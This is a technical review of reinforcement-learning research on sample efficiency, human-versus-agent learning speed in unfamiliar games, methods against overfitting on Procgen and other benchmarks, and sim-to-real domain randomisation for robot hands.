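The order of the last few rows means little. Neither paper includes EfficientZero V2 in its table, and Kim and colleagues also leave out BBF. Even within one table, the ranking of two agents can depend on whether they are compared by mean or median score. BBF had a higher mean than Chen's agent, 2.25 against 1.80, but a lower median, 0.92 against 1.05.

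Training takes so much compute that most papers on Atari 100k had reported only a few runs per game when Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran several published agents 100 times on each game and found that comparing average scores alone often led to different conclusions from a proper statistical analysis. They recommended reporting interquartile means with confidence intervals, which many later papers do.

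Suppose two methods are equally good and each one's overall score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. If a researcher runs each method three times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.08, so a gap of 0.1 or more will appear by chance in about 22% of comparisons. With 100 runs each, the standard error falls to 0.014, and a gap that large would almost never appear.

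Some differences reported in recent work are still too small to distinguish from noise. Kim and colleagues ran each version of their agent ten times in Craftax-classic. Better encoding of each token's position raised the return from 68.6% to 71.9%, and the matching step raised it to 72.5%. The second gain is smaller than its standard error, so most of the improvement probably came from the position encoding rather than from the matching step, which is the method's main idea.

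### People and agents on unfamiliar games

Atari scores compare an agent's final skill with a person's, but not how quickly each learned. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared learning speed, using data from 32 people who played unfamiliar games in a brain scanner. The players were split into two groups, and each group played six games. These are counted as 12 in the paper, but five were the same for both groups, so there were seven different games. In one, Bait, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes to reach a key and then a door. Players saw only coloured squares with abstract symbols and had to discover the rules. Each game had nine levels, with one minute of play on each.

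Botos and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement-learning agents, EfficientZero V2 and double DQN, on the same games. Double DQN is a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. The researchers also tested eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn a game only from the record of play in their input.

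For each level, they counted the steps a player took before its first win. They then measured how far each agent's distribution of these counts lay from the human one:

$$W = \int_0^1 \left|\log q_{\text{agent}}(u) - \log q_{\text{human}}(u)\right| du$$

where $q(u)$ is the number of steps within which a fraction $u$ of the first wins came. If an agent always needs twice as many steps as people, $W$ is the logarithm of 2.

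The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, which makes a great difference. Double DQN's distance of 3.07 would mean about 22 times as many steps with natural logarithms and about 1,200 times with base 10. The medians for individual games fit natural logarithms much better. In five games, double DQN's median was roughly 4 to 20 times the human one, and in the worst case, Zelda, it was 386 times. On that assumption, the distances translate as follows:

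| Player | Distance from people | Approximate ratio of steps |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2, with warm-up levels | 3.22 | 25 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| Least human-like reasoning model (DeepSeek V4-Flash) | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Most human-like reasoning model (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 0.28 | 1.3 |

The ratios have no direction, because the measure counts faster and slower learning alike. DeepSeek V4-Pro often needed fewer steps than people did.

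The reasoning models had several advantages. Their instructions described how grid games generally work and included hints about discovering rules. They received each screen as text listing the objects' colours and positions, so they did not have to interpret an image. The deep reinforcement-learning agents also received symbolic input, with a separate layer for each type of object, so the input format does not explain why they learned more slowly. Unlike people, the reasoning models also had unlimited time to think between moves.

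First-win counts also leave out levels that a player never won. People solved 75% of levels. DeepSeek V3.2, the best reasoning model on this measure, solved 65%, V4-Pro solved at most 55%, and Double DQN solved 28%. When V3.2 had to act without writing out its reasoning, its rate fell to 18%.

People also improved more after their first win. They needed a median of 32 steps for each later win on the same level, while the reasoning models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours. EfficientZero V2 needed only 40 steps, so its weakness was learning the games rather than playing them afterward.

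Trained agents do better in other tests. *AtariBench* (2026) compared reinforcement-learning agents that had already trained on each game with models that can interpret images. The trained agents came first in 14 of 16 Atari games over 30 seconds of play.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a paper in which Julian Togelius and colleagues propose a harder target, a general game player that learns any new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They also found that language models played unfamiliar games surprisingly badly. The 2026 results supersede that finding for simple grid games presented as text, but not for long commercial video games.

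### What people know before they start

An adult playing a new game already has years of experience with objects, obstacles, tools and other games, whereas double DQN starts with random weights. Counting only the steps within the game therefore exaggerates how efficiently people learn.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this knowledge matters. It redrew a simple platform game to hide familiar information, such as what an object was or which surfaces the player could stand on, while keeping the underlying game the same. Hiding some of this information increased the time people needed from about two minutes to more than 20. General assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike, helped people the most.

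Prior knowledge therefore accounted for at least a factor of ten in that game. We can't use this figure to adjust the 22-fold difference that Botos and colleagues found, because the games were different. Their coloured squares had already removed many clues about what objects were, but people could still assume that objects persist and that walls block movement.

People can also learn from one another. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play similar games, some with written advice from an earlier player. The advice sped up learning by steering players away from risky moves and towards important discoveries. A sentence such as "yellow kills you" can save a player several lives, but an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning agent cannot read it.

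The reasoning models had also learned beforehand from enormous amounts of text, which Botos and colleagues acknowledge they could not control for. Their comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of prior knowledge than for any particular way of learning.

EfficientZero V2 also seems slower or faster than people in these games depending on whether its earlier practice counts. It practised on three simplified levels before each game, and its distance of 3.22 includes the steps it spent on them. In a table that appears to leave those steps out, its median number of steps to a first win was 66 in one game and 31 in another, compared with 71 and 46 for people.

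The objection makes the comparison with people fairer, but it doesn't reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. A developer who starts with random weights still has to supply all of it, whatever the reason people need less.

### More updates for each step

Raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per environment step, is the most direct way to use less experience. Multiplying this ratio by the batch size gives the average number of times an agent trains on each transition. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, so with batches of 32 it trains on each transition about eight times. BBF performs best at a ratio of 8, which with the same batch size means training on each transition 256 times.

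With a replay ratio of 8, BBF makes 800,000 updates over 100,000 steps. DQN makes 12.5 million updates over 200 million frames (50 million steps), which is about 16 times as many updates but 500 times as much experience. Each BBF update also takes far more computation because its network is much larger.

The gains diminish as the ratio rises. Feigenbaum and colleagues could run BBF only at a ratio of 2, where its interquartile mean was 0.84. The 1.05 in Chen's table presumably comes from a ratio of 8. If so, four times as many updates raised the score by about a quarter, although the two figures come from different studies.

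Feigenbaum and colleagues then tried using more computation in two other ways. Making BBF's network five times as wide lowered its score to 0.72 and made training take 14 times as long. They suspect that the larger network overfitted. Training five networks of the original size and averaging their value estimates raised the score to 0.96.

Averaging helps because the networks make partly independent errors. If the errors were fully independent, the average of five estimates would have less than half the error of one. Training takes about eight times as long as BBF's, because each of the five networks needs the estimates of all five to compute its targets. The averaged agent beat BBF in 15 of 26 games, which is weak evidence by itself, because if the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that favourable about 28% of the time.

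High replay ratios can also destabilise learning. Chen and colleagues describe how repeated training on a rewarded action can inflate its value. Suppose firing a shot earns 1 point and nothing follows, so its correct value is 1. The screen looks almost the same after the shot, so an update that raises the value of firing before the shot also raises it afterwards. The next target then includes the value of firing again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, then 2.97, and so on towards a limit of

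$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

In the Atari game Alien, they found that the action with the highest estimated value in the next state was unusually often the one the agent had just taken. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since continuing in the same direction is often the right move. Their remedy excludes the previous action from the target whenever that action earned a reward, which would make the target too low if repeating it was the best choice.

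They also tracked how unevenly the weights grew. For each layer, they divided the largest absolute weight by the 99th percentile of the absolute weights. This ratio rose during training, and it rose more at higher replay ratios. They treat this rise as a sign of plasticity loss, and their agent resets any layer whose ratio gets too high.

### When experience is cheap

Saving steps is not always worth the extra computation. In a fast simulator, a developer can run thousands of copies of a robot at once and finish training sooner with an algorithm that wastes most of its experience. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents trained this way solve simulated humanoid tasks in little wall-clock time but need far more interactions than agents such as BBF.

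They still consider sample efficiency important because algorithms that need huge amounts of simulated data rarely transfer well to the real world, running many simulators uses a lot of energy, and steps in detailed simulators can be slow. They also cite earlier work suggesting that agents that learn more from fewer attempts tend to cope better with change.

Their own method lets agents learn from less experience without slowing training, so greater sample efficiency does not always require more computation. It divides a layer's features into groups and rescales each group so that its values are positive and add up to 1. The features therefore cannot grow without limit, and one can grow only if others in its group shrink, so usually only a few are large. Agents controlling simulated humanoids reached high returns in fewer steps.

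### More levels or more practice on each

Developers also have to decide how to divide a fixed number of training steps among levels. With 200 million steps, an agent can train for 400,000 steps on each of 500 levels, or 20,000 on each of 10,000 levels. If an attempt takes 1,000 steps, the agent gets 400 attempts per level in the first case and 20 in the second.

The difference matters most when success is rare. Suppose an untrained agent finds the reward in 1% of attempts. It then has a 98% chance of finding the reward at least once in 400 attempts on a level, but only an 18% chance in 20. If every level required a completely different solution, spreading the budget over more levels would leave most of them unsolved.

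Levels from one generator usually have much in common, so practice on one helps with the others. The CoinRun agent that got a new level in every episode averaged only 128 steps on each, yet it showed no gap between training and test scores. In many Procgen games, training on more levels even improved the training score. Depth and breadth therefore do conflict, but less than one would expect from the step counts alone, and how much depends on what the levels share. The conflict is harder to avoid when each new setting takes a lot of work to create, as when someone has to rebuild a robot's workspace.

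Reusing data more heavily does not resolve this conflict. A replay buffer contains only levels the agent has visited, and extra updates on those levels give the agent more chances to memorise them. A world model can generate new sequences of events, but it learned its rules from the same levels.

When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues gave their Procgen agents larger networks, the agents learned from fewer steps and also did better on unseen levels. The wider BBF network gave the opposite result, but under different conditions. It trained repeatedly on 100,000 steps of a single game, while the Procgen agents had up to 200 million steps of fresh experience across many levels. A larger network seems to help when the data are too varied for memorising to be the easiest solution.

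Chen and colleagues' agent offers some further evidence that efficiency and generalisation can improve together. The agent, which had done well on Atari 100k, was trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps. Its average score on unseen levels was 0.40, on the scale where 1 is close to the maximum, compared with 0.33 for the original PPO agents. It gained most in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and Dodgeball, and had more trouble in Heist and Maze, where rewards are rare. It was compared only with PPO, and without training scores it is unclear whether it overfitted less or learned more from the same number of steps.

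## Controlled comparisons of methods against overfitting

To show that a method reduces overfitting and does not just speed up learning, an experiment must compare it with a baseline that had the same training levels and a similar amount of training, and must measure scores on both training and unseen levels. Most such comparisons use CoinRun or Procgen.

### Penalties and noise

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested four methods that developers of image classifiers have long used against overfitting. Their baseline scored 99.16 on the training levels and 80.25 on new ones.

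- An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which keeps the weights small.
- Dropout switches off a random fraction of neurons at each update, so the network cannot depend on any one of them.
- Batch normalisation rescales each layer's activations by the average and spread of the current batch.
- Augmentation alters the training pictures, in this case by covering random rectangles with random colours.

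Dropout, an L2 penalty, data augmentation and batch normalisation all improved generalisation. Dropout helped less than the L2 penalty and needed twice as many training steps. Combining the other three worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they correct much the same problem.

Cobbe and colleagues also added noise to the agent's behaviour, either by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by giving PPO a larger bonus for spreading its probability over several actions. Each change improved generalisation more than any of the standard tools did, although these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others. Combining noise with the standard tools brought little benefit, and the researchers could not explain why.

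Noise worked in CoinRun, but it does not work in every game. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tested random starts and sticky actions in grid mazes. IBAC-SNI, which adds noise inside the network and limits how much information passes through it, raised PPO's average score on unseen levels by only 3% across the 16 Procgen games.

### Altering the picture

That figure comes from *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), which mainly studied augmentation. Augmentation shows the agent the same situation in many colours or positions, so a background colour no longer predicts the right action and the network is less likely to rely on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which alters the agent's observations without changing the learning algorithm. In tests on three Procgen games,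 PPO with suitable augmentation could beat ordinary PPO trained on twice as many levels. For a rough sense of scale, doubling the number of CoinRun levels from 500 to 1,000 raised Cobbe's baseline on new levels from 80.25 to 84.84.

Altering the pictures in this way creates a problem for PPO. PPO learns from actions that a slightly older policy chose, and corrects for the difference by weighting each action by a ratio:

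$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Before any update, the two policies are identical and the ratio is 1. RAD, however, computes the numerator from the altered picture $f(s)$ and the denominator from the original. Suppose the agent jumped with a probability of 0.5, and the same network gives jumping a probability of 0.1 when the picture changes colour. The ratio is then 0.2, although the policy has not changed, and PPO gives the jump a fifth of the weight it should have. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) gives the same diagnosis, that the policy on altered pictures is too far from the policy that gathered the data. Some alterations also change the correct action. Mirroring the picture, for example, swaps left and right.

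DrAC, the method that Raileanu and colleagues propose, uses only original pictures for PPO's own objective and adds two penalties:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

$G_\pi$ is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the original and altered pictures, and $G_V$ is the squared difference between the value estimates for the two pictures. The penalties push the network to respond the same way to both pictures without distorting the ratio.

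The table shows average scores over all 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels. PPO's score is set to 100 separately for training and unseen levels:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103 | 103 |
| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, automatic choice | 119 | 140 |
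| DrAC, random choice | 100 | 103 |
| PLR (chooses levels, not pictures) | 107 | 128 |

RAD and DrAC raised scores more on unseen levels than on training levels, so they did more than speed up learning. The difference between RAD and DrAC was smaller than the variation between runs, about 10 points. When an algorithm chose the augmentation, the penalties made a larger difference, raising the score from 126 to 140.

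The automatic version favours augmentations that have recently coincided with high returns and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, as the grid-world agent did for rarely tried actions. Picking augmentations at random instead removed nearly all the benefit. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists random cropping as the augmentation for nine of the 16 games. Changing colours is a natural choice for Climber, whose backgrounds vary greatly between levels.

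### Choosing levels by what the agent can still learn

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) changes how often the agent practises each level. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe its selection cycle in *Imagined Autocurricula*. In the coin game, the cycle would run as follows.

1. The program decides at random whether to give the agent a new level or one it has played before.
2. For a replay, it draws a level from the mixture $(1-\rho)P_S + \rho P_C$, where $P_S$ favours levels with high scores, $P_C$ favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, and $\rho$ sets the balance.
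3. The agent plays the level and trains on the experience.
4. The program gives the level a new score based on its temporal-difference errors, the gaps between the agent's value estimates and their targets.

Suppose the coin is worth 10 and the agent's value estimate just before reaching it is 2. The error is 8, so the level gets a high score. In a level the agent has mastered, the estimate might be 9.9 and the error 0.1. An impossible level also ends up with a low score, because the agent learns to predict no reward and gets none. The program therefore concentrates on levels that are neither mastered nor impossible.

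The scores go out of date as the agent improves, so $P_C$ favors levels the agent hasn't played recently. Suppose levels A, B and C have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent last played them 5, 15 and 80 episodes ago. If $P_C$ is proportional to waiting time, the other term is proportional to score, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the program draws A 54.5% of the time, B 28.5% and C 17%. Without $P_C$, it would draw C only 10% of the time.

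In Raileanu's comparison, PLR raised the average score on unseen levels by 28% and on training levels by 7%.

Other methods design new levels as well as choosing among existing ones. They look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. An impossible level has no regret, because even the best policy fails. The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. A third network designs levels to increase that difference. ACCEL makes small changes to levels with high regret and keeps the changed versions that also have high regret.

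PAIRED and ACCEL require control over how levels are made. All three methods are also limited to what the generator can produce. If the generator always puts the coin on the right, no selection of levels will teach the agent to look for it elsewhere.

### Acting under uncertainty

Augmentation teaches an agent to ignore details that differ between levels. But in a maze the agent needs those details, because each maze has its own solution. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) took this to an extreme by hiding the walls and the goal in Procgen's Maze, so that the picture showed almost nothing about the level. They trained an agent with memory on 128 of these mazes. It solved 85% of them but did about as well as random play on new ones. Such an agent can bump into walls, work out which training maze it is in and follow the route it has memorised.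 Removing misleading visual cues therefore does not always prevent overfitting.

LEEP, the ensemble method that Ghosh and colleagues derived from the epistemic POMDP, trains four PPO policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to the combination of all four. The combination gives each action the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

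At a junction where the agent can go left or right, one policy might give left a probability of 0.9 and another 0.2. The combination takes the highest probability for each action, 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, and rescales them to 53% and 47%. If the policies gave left 0.9 and 0.95, the combination would choose it about 90% of the time. The agent therefore acts nearly at random where its policies disagree and decisively where they agree, as it should according to the theory.

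Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, using 200 training levels and the same total number of steps as PPO. LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than at the start, but LEEP's did not. An ensemble of four policies trained without LEEP's penalty scored higher than PPO but lower than LEEP, so the ensemble alone does not explain the gain.

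Choosing at random is a slow way to explore a maze. Zisselman and colleagues replaced it with a policy trained to explore. This policy ignores the game's reward and receives

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken version of the current picture and $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar picture from earlier in the episode. Going somewhere new earns more than staying near familiar places. In Maze, the policy learned to visit every reachable square and avoid the goal, since reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards.

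This exploratory behaviour generalised much better than reward-seeking behaviour. With 200 training levels, these were the generalisation gaps:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained for the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The researchers suggest that reward leads an agent to one specific route that it can memorise, whereas exploration is too varied to memorise easily.

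Their full method, ExpGen, adds an ensemble of reward-seeking policies. The agent takes an action when the ensemble agrees on it, and otherwise follows the exploration policy until it reaches a place where the ensemble agrees again. ExpGen solved 74% of new Heist levels and 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% of new mazes for the previous best method.

Exploring carries little risk in a maze, where a wrong turn only wastes time. It is likely to help less in games where a wrong move is fatal or the main difficulty is misleading colours. To get the best results across all of Procgen, Zisselman and colleagues combined ExpGen with IDAAC, which separates the policy and value networks.

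### Learning to adapt during a test

LEEP and ExpGen add rules for acting under uncertainty. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent to learn such behaviour itself, by measuring how well it does on a new task after a little experience of it. In the earlier example, half of all environments reward the left door and half the right. If an agent has ten attempts in each environment, it finds 5 prizes on average by always choosing the same door, and 9.5 by remembering its first result and switching when necessary.

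Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, divide meta-learning methods into two groups. Gradient-based methods such as MAML train starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Memory-based methods such as RL² keep the weights fixed during the test, and the agent adapts using what it has stored in memory.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, introduced in 2023, is a large memory-based agent for tasks in a simulated 3D world. Hoppmann and Scholz identify an automated curriculum and distillation as two important parts of its training. The curriculum chooses suitable tasks, as PLR does, and in distillation a new network first learns to imitate an existing one. If such agents have several attempts at each test task, their scores are not directly comparable with zero-shot scores on Procgen.

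Memory does not guarantee adaptation. The agent in the invisible mazes, for example, used its memory to recognise levels. Results from Cobbe and colleagues suggest how much variety in training a recurrent network, which has memory, may need. Their agents could see only a 9-by-9 patch of each maze. After training on 1,000 mazes, they scored 92.1 on those and 68.1 on new ones. With 16,000 mazes the scores were 99.2 and 87.5, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000. In ordinary CoinRun, the same basic network without memory had needed about 16,000 levels to close the gap.

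### Training inside imagined levels

A world model can generate extra experience when new levels are scarce. Güzel and colleagues propose IMAC, a method that learns entirely from recorded play. For each of seven Procgen games, they collected a million transitions on 200 levels from a mixture of expert, mediocre and random players. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to predict the next screen, then froze it.

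The agent then practised inside the model. Each imagined "level" was a recorded starting screen and a number of steps for which to continue from it. Half the time the program chose both at random, and the other half it used PLR to return to combinations with high scores. These are results on unseen levels for five of the games:

| Training method | CoinRun | Jumper | Maze | Heist | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
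| Copying the recorded actions | 5.31 | 3.92 | 4.03 | 2.10 | 4.68 |
| IQL, an offline reinforcement-learning method | 4.96 | 2.35 | 1.98 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| World model, random selection | 5.36 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 2.19 | 4.55 |
| World model, selection by PLR | 6.20 | 5.78 | 5.41 | 2.91 | 5.61 |

The world model with random selection did little better than copying the data in most of these games, so much of the improvement came from choosing what to practise. The study used only three runs per method, and the table has no training scores to show whether the agents overfitted less. IMAC's world model learned from only 200 levels, and its Heist score is slightly below the 3.15 that random play earned in Keshari's tests.

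### Keeping a world model's predictions consistent

World models are also vulnerable to changes in appearance. An unfamiliar background distorts the agent's latent state, and the error can then grow with every step of a plan.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, tried to prevent this in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with predicted latent states. Half of each training batch consists of pictures shifted by a few pixels. The other half gets the same shift and then a strong change, an unrelated image laid over the scene. The model rolls both halves forward, and at each step the loss is

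$$\lVert d(\hat z_t, a_t) - z^w_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the model, $\hat z_t$ its current latent state, $a_t$ the action and $z^w_{t+1}$ the latent state of the true next picture with only the small shift. The model therefore has to predict the same future whether or not the first picture was distorted. A second loss brings the latent states of the two versions of a picture closer together.

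All the agents trained on clean pictures and then faced seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds and lighting. Average returns over ten runs were:

| Agent | Movement tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM, the best other method | 752.0 | 91.8 |

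VIGOR learned about as quickly as TD-MPC2. It scored slightly higher than SRM on the movement tasks. On the arm tasks, its average was much higher than SRM's, but the interquartile means were closer (58.7 against 50.5), so unusually high scores account for much of the difference in averages.

Tests that removed parts of the method support the explanation. On two arm tasks, performance fell to 46% of the full method's without the prediction loss and to 88% without the second loss. Applying the strong change to every picture also cut performance on two movement tasks, to 48%. Camera rotation remained difficult, and Park and colleagues leave changes in physics and goals to future work.

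Planning agents can also fail because of the goals they set themselves. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) found that many of them pursue imagined states that are impossible to reach. Several kinds of planning agent performed significantly better after learning to estimate whether each target was feasible and to reject those that weren't.

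### Pessimism and symmetry in fixed datasets

Three common offline methods, IQL, CQL and BCQ, did worse than copying the recorded actions in every game that Güzel and colleagues tested. Such methods often penalise actions missing from the data, an approach called pessimism. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its strength, whereas some other researchers have concluded that pessimism should be as mild as possible.

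The test task is a two-jointed arm whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits somewhere on the circle, and rotating the arm and circle together does not change which movements are best. Suppose the correct movement is worth 1.0 and a wrong one 0.6 at every shoulder position. Lowering the wrong movement's value by 10 everywhere makes the estimate very inaccurate but preserves the symmetry. If the data include the wrong movement at some positions but not others, a pessimistic method lowers its value unevenly. The correct movement still looks best at every training position, but the network learns a false difference between positions.

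Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks and under strict assumptions, symmetric pessimism of any size allows perfect generalisation if the best action is far enough ahead of the others. They also construct cases in which much milder but asymmetric pessimism guarantees failure. To check this with ordinary networks, they trained on four shoulder positions 90° apart, using value targets that they had set by hand, and tested at other angles:

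| Largest reduction in value | Return with symmetric targets | Return with asymmetric targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The last asymmetric agent also did badly in training, where it scored 0.51, so overfitting does not fully explain its result.

Real datasets are rarely symmetric, so the researchers used augmentation to impose the symmetry. They trained IQL on mixed-quality data from a single shoulder position. It scored 0.34 at new angles without augmentation and 0.68 when it also trained on copies rotated by multiples of 90°. Penalizing differences between the network's outputs for original and rotated inputs, as DrAC does, raised the score to 0.96. The penalty makes the outputs match even where the data are too poor to make them accurate.

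This result is consistent with Ni and colleagues' finding that penalising untried actions can stop an agent from discovering a better slot machine. In the arm task, the agent has nothing to discover during the test, because the symmetry determines the best movement. The evidence comes from one simple task in which the researchers knew the symmetry beforehand.

### Matching methods to shifts

New Procgen levels often change appearance and layout together, so the table lists each result under the change it mainly concerns. "No trial" means none of the comparisons above tested that shift separately. It does not mean the method fails there or that nobody has tested it.

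| Method | Appearance | Layout | Dynamics | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and noise | No trial | Helped in CoinRun | No trial | No trial |
| Image augmentation | Helped in most Procgen games | Little help in Maze and Heist | No trial | No trial |
| Choosing levels (PLR) | No trial | Helped on average in Procgen | No trial | No trial |
| LEEP and ExpGen | No trial | Helped in Maze and Heist | No trial | No trial |
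| Adaptation through memory | No trial | Closed the gap with 128,000 mazes | No trial | No trial |
| Imagined levels (IMAC) | No trial | Helped in seven Procgen games | No trial | No trial |
| Consistent latent states (VIGOR) | Helped, except with camera rotation | No trial | No trial | No trial |
| Output consistency with fixed data | No trial | Helped with a rotated arm | No trial | No trial |

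To handle changes in dynamics, developers usually vary a simulator's physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. Langosco's experiment with randomly placed coins suggests a similar approach for changes in goal, moving the goal from its usual location in some training levels.

Augmentation has the best independent support. Raileanu and colleagues reimplemented RAD with an improved form of cropping and found a large gain across Procgen, and they also found a gain for PLR. Both were alternatives to their own method, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits. Farebrother and colleagues found that L2 penalties and dropout helped DQN on altered Atari games, which agrees with the CoinRun results. The evidence above for ExpGen, IMAC and VIGOR comes from the groups that developed them, and IMAC and PLR share an author.

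## Evidence from robots and game systems outside their training conditions

None of the trials in the last table tested a change in dynamics, but every robot trained in a simulator faces one when it moves to the real world, because its motors, joints and surroundings never behave exactly as they did in training. Game programs that play against the public face a different problem, since their opponents can look for weaknesses.

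### Why robots train in simulation

A physical robot collects data slowly, and its errors can destroy it. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that racing drones can fly at more than 80 km/h and that a single crash often wrecks one.

Crashes in a simulator do no damage, but its physics is only approximate. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) sent the same series of commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one, and the joints moved to visibly different positions. The two outer joints of the simulated fingers bent by about the same amount, whereas in the real fingers, as in human ones, the one nearer the palm bent first. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger to correct this, but they could not model everything.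 They made only a rough attempt to match the behaviour of the Rubik's cube, which has 26 outer pieces that rub, catch and snap into place.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains the agent in many slightly different simulators, in the hope that the real world will fall within their range.

1. The developer chooses which parameters to vary and over what range. For a walking robot, these might be floor friction from 0.4 to 0.8, a load of 1 to 3 kilograms and a delay of 0 to 40 milliseconds between a command and the motor's response.
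2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for every parameter and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.
3. One policy trains on all these episodes. It never receives the values directly.
4. The developer freezes the policy and runs it on the real robot.

Each set of values is a context, and training aims to maximize the policy's average return across contexts. A real floor with a friction of 0.2 would still require extrapolation. Developers therefore usually calibrate the simulator against the robot first, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes, so that the randomized ranges include the real values. They also often give the policy memory, so that it can infer how slippery the floor is from the robot's last few steps.

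An early version of the idea varied the simulated images instead of the physics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres without training on real images, and could guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene. However, the network was an object detector, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

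### The robot hand and the cube

Akkaya and colleagues used randomisation for both vision and control. With randomisation, their vision network's error in estimating the cube's orientation rose from 4° to 6.5° in simulation but fell from 129° to 7.8° on real images.

For control, they randomised friction, the size and mass of the cube, delays, sensor noise and gravity. Choosing these ranges by hand had taken months in an earlier project, so they automated the process. Training began with a single calibrated simulator. The program regularly set one parameter to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The range grew if the policy did well and shrank if it did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

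The training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, spread over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. A complete solution took 43 of them, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. Each policy had ten attempts on the real hand:

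| Training and sensing | Average moves completed | Half the solution | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The trials in the first three rows used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. The 20% is two successes in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

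The study's best-controlled comparison used a simpler task, turning a block to a target orientation. Two policies trained for the same time with the same network and settings, one with manually set ranges and the other with automatic ranges. They scored about the same in simulation, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successes in a row out of a maximum of 50, but on the real hand they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. The researchers took the manual ranges from the earlier project and did not retune them for the modified hand, so the comparison does not show that automatic ranges beat carefully chosen ones.

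Akkaya and colleagues also reran the policy from that earlier project. It had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but now averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware had changed. A policy that transfers successfully to a robot may therefore stop working well on it after a few months of repairs and upgrades.

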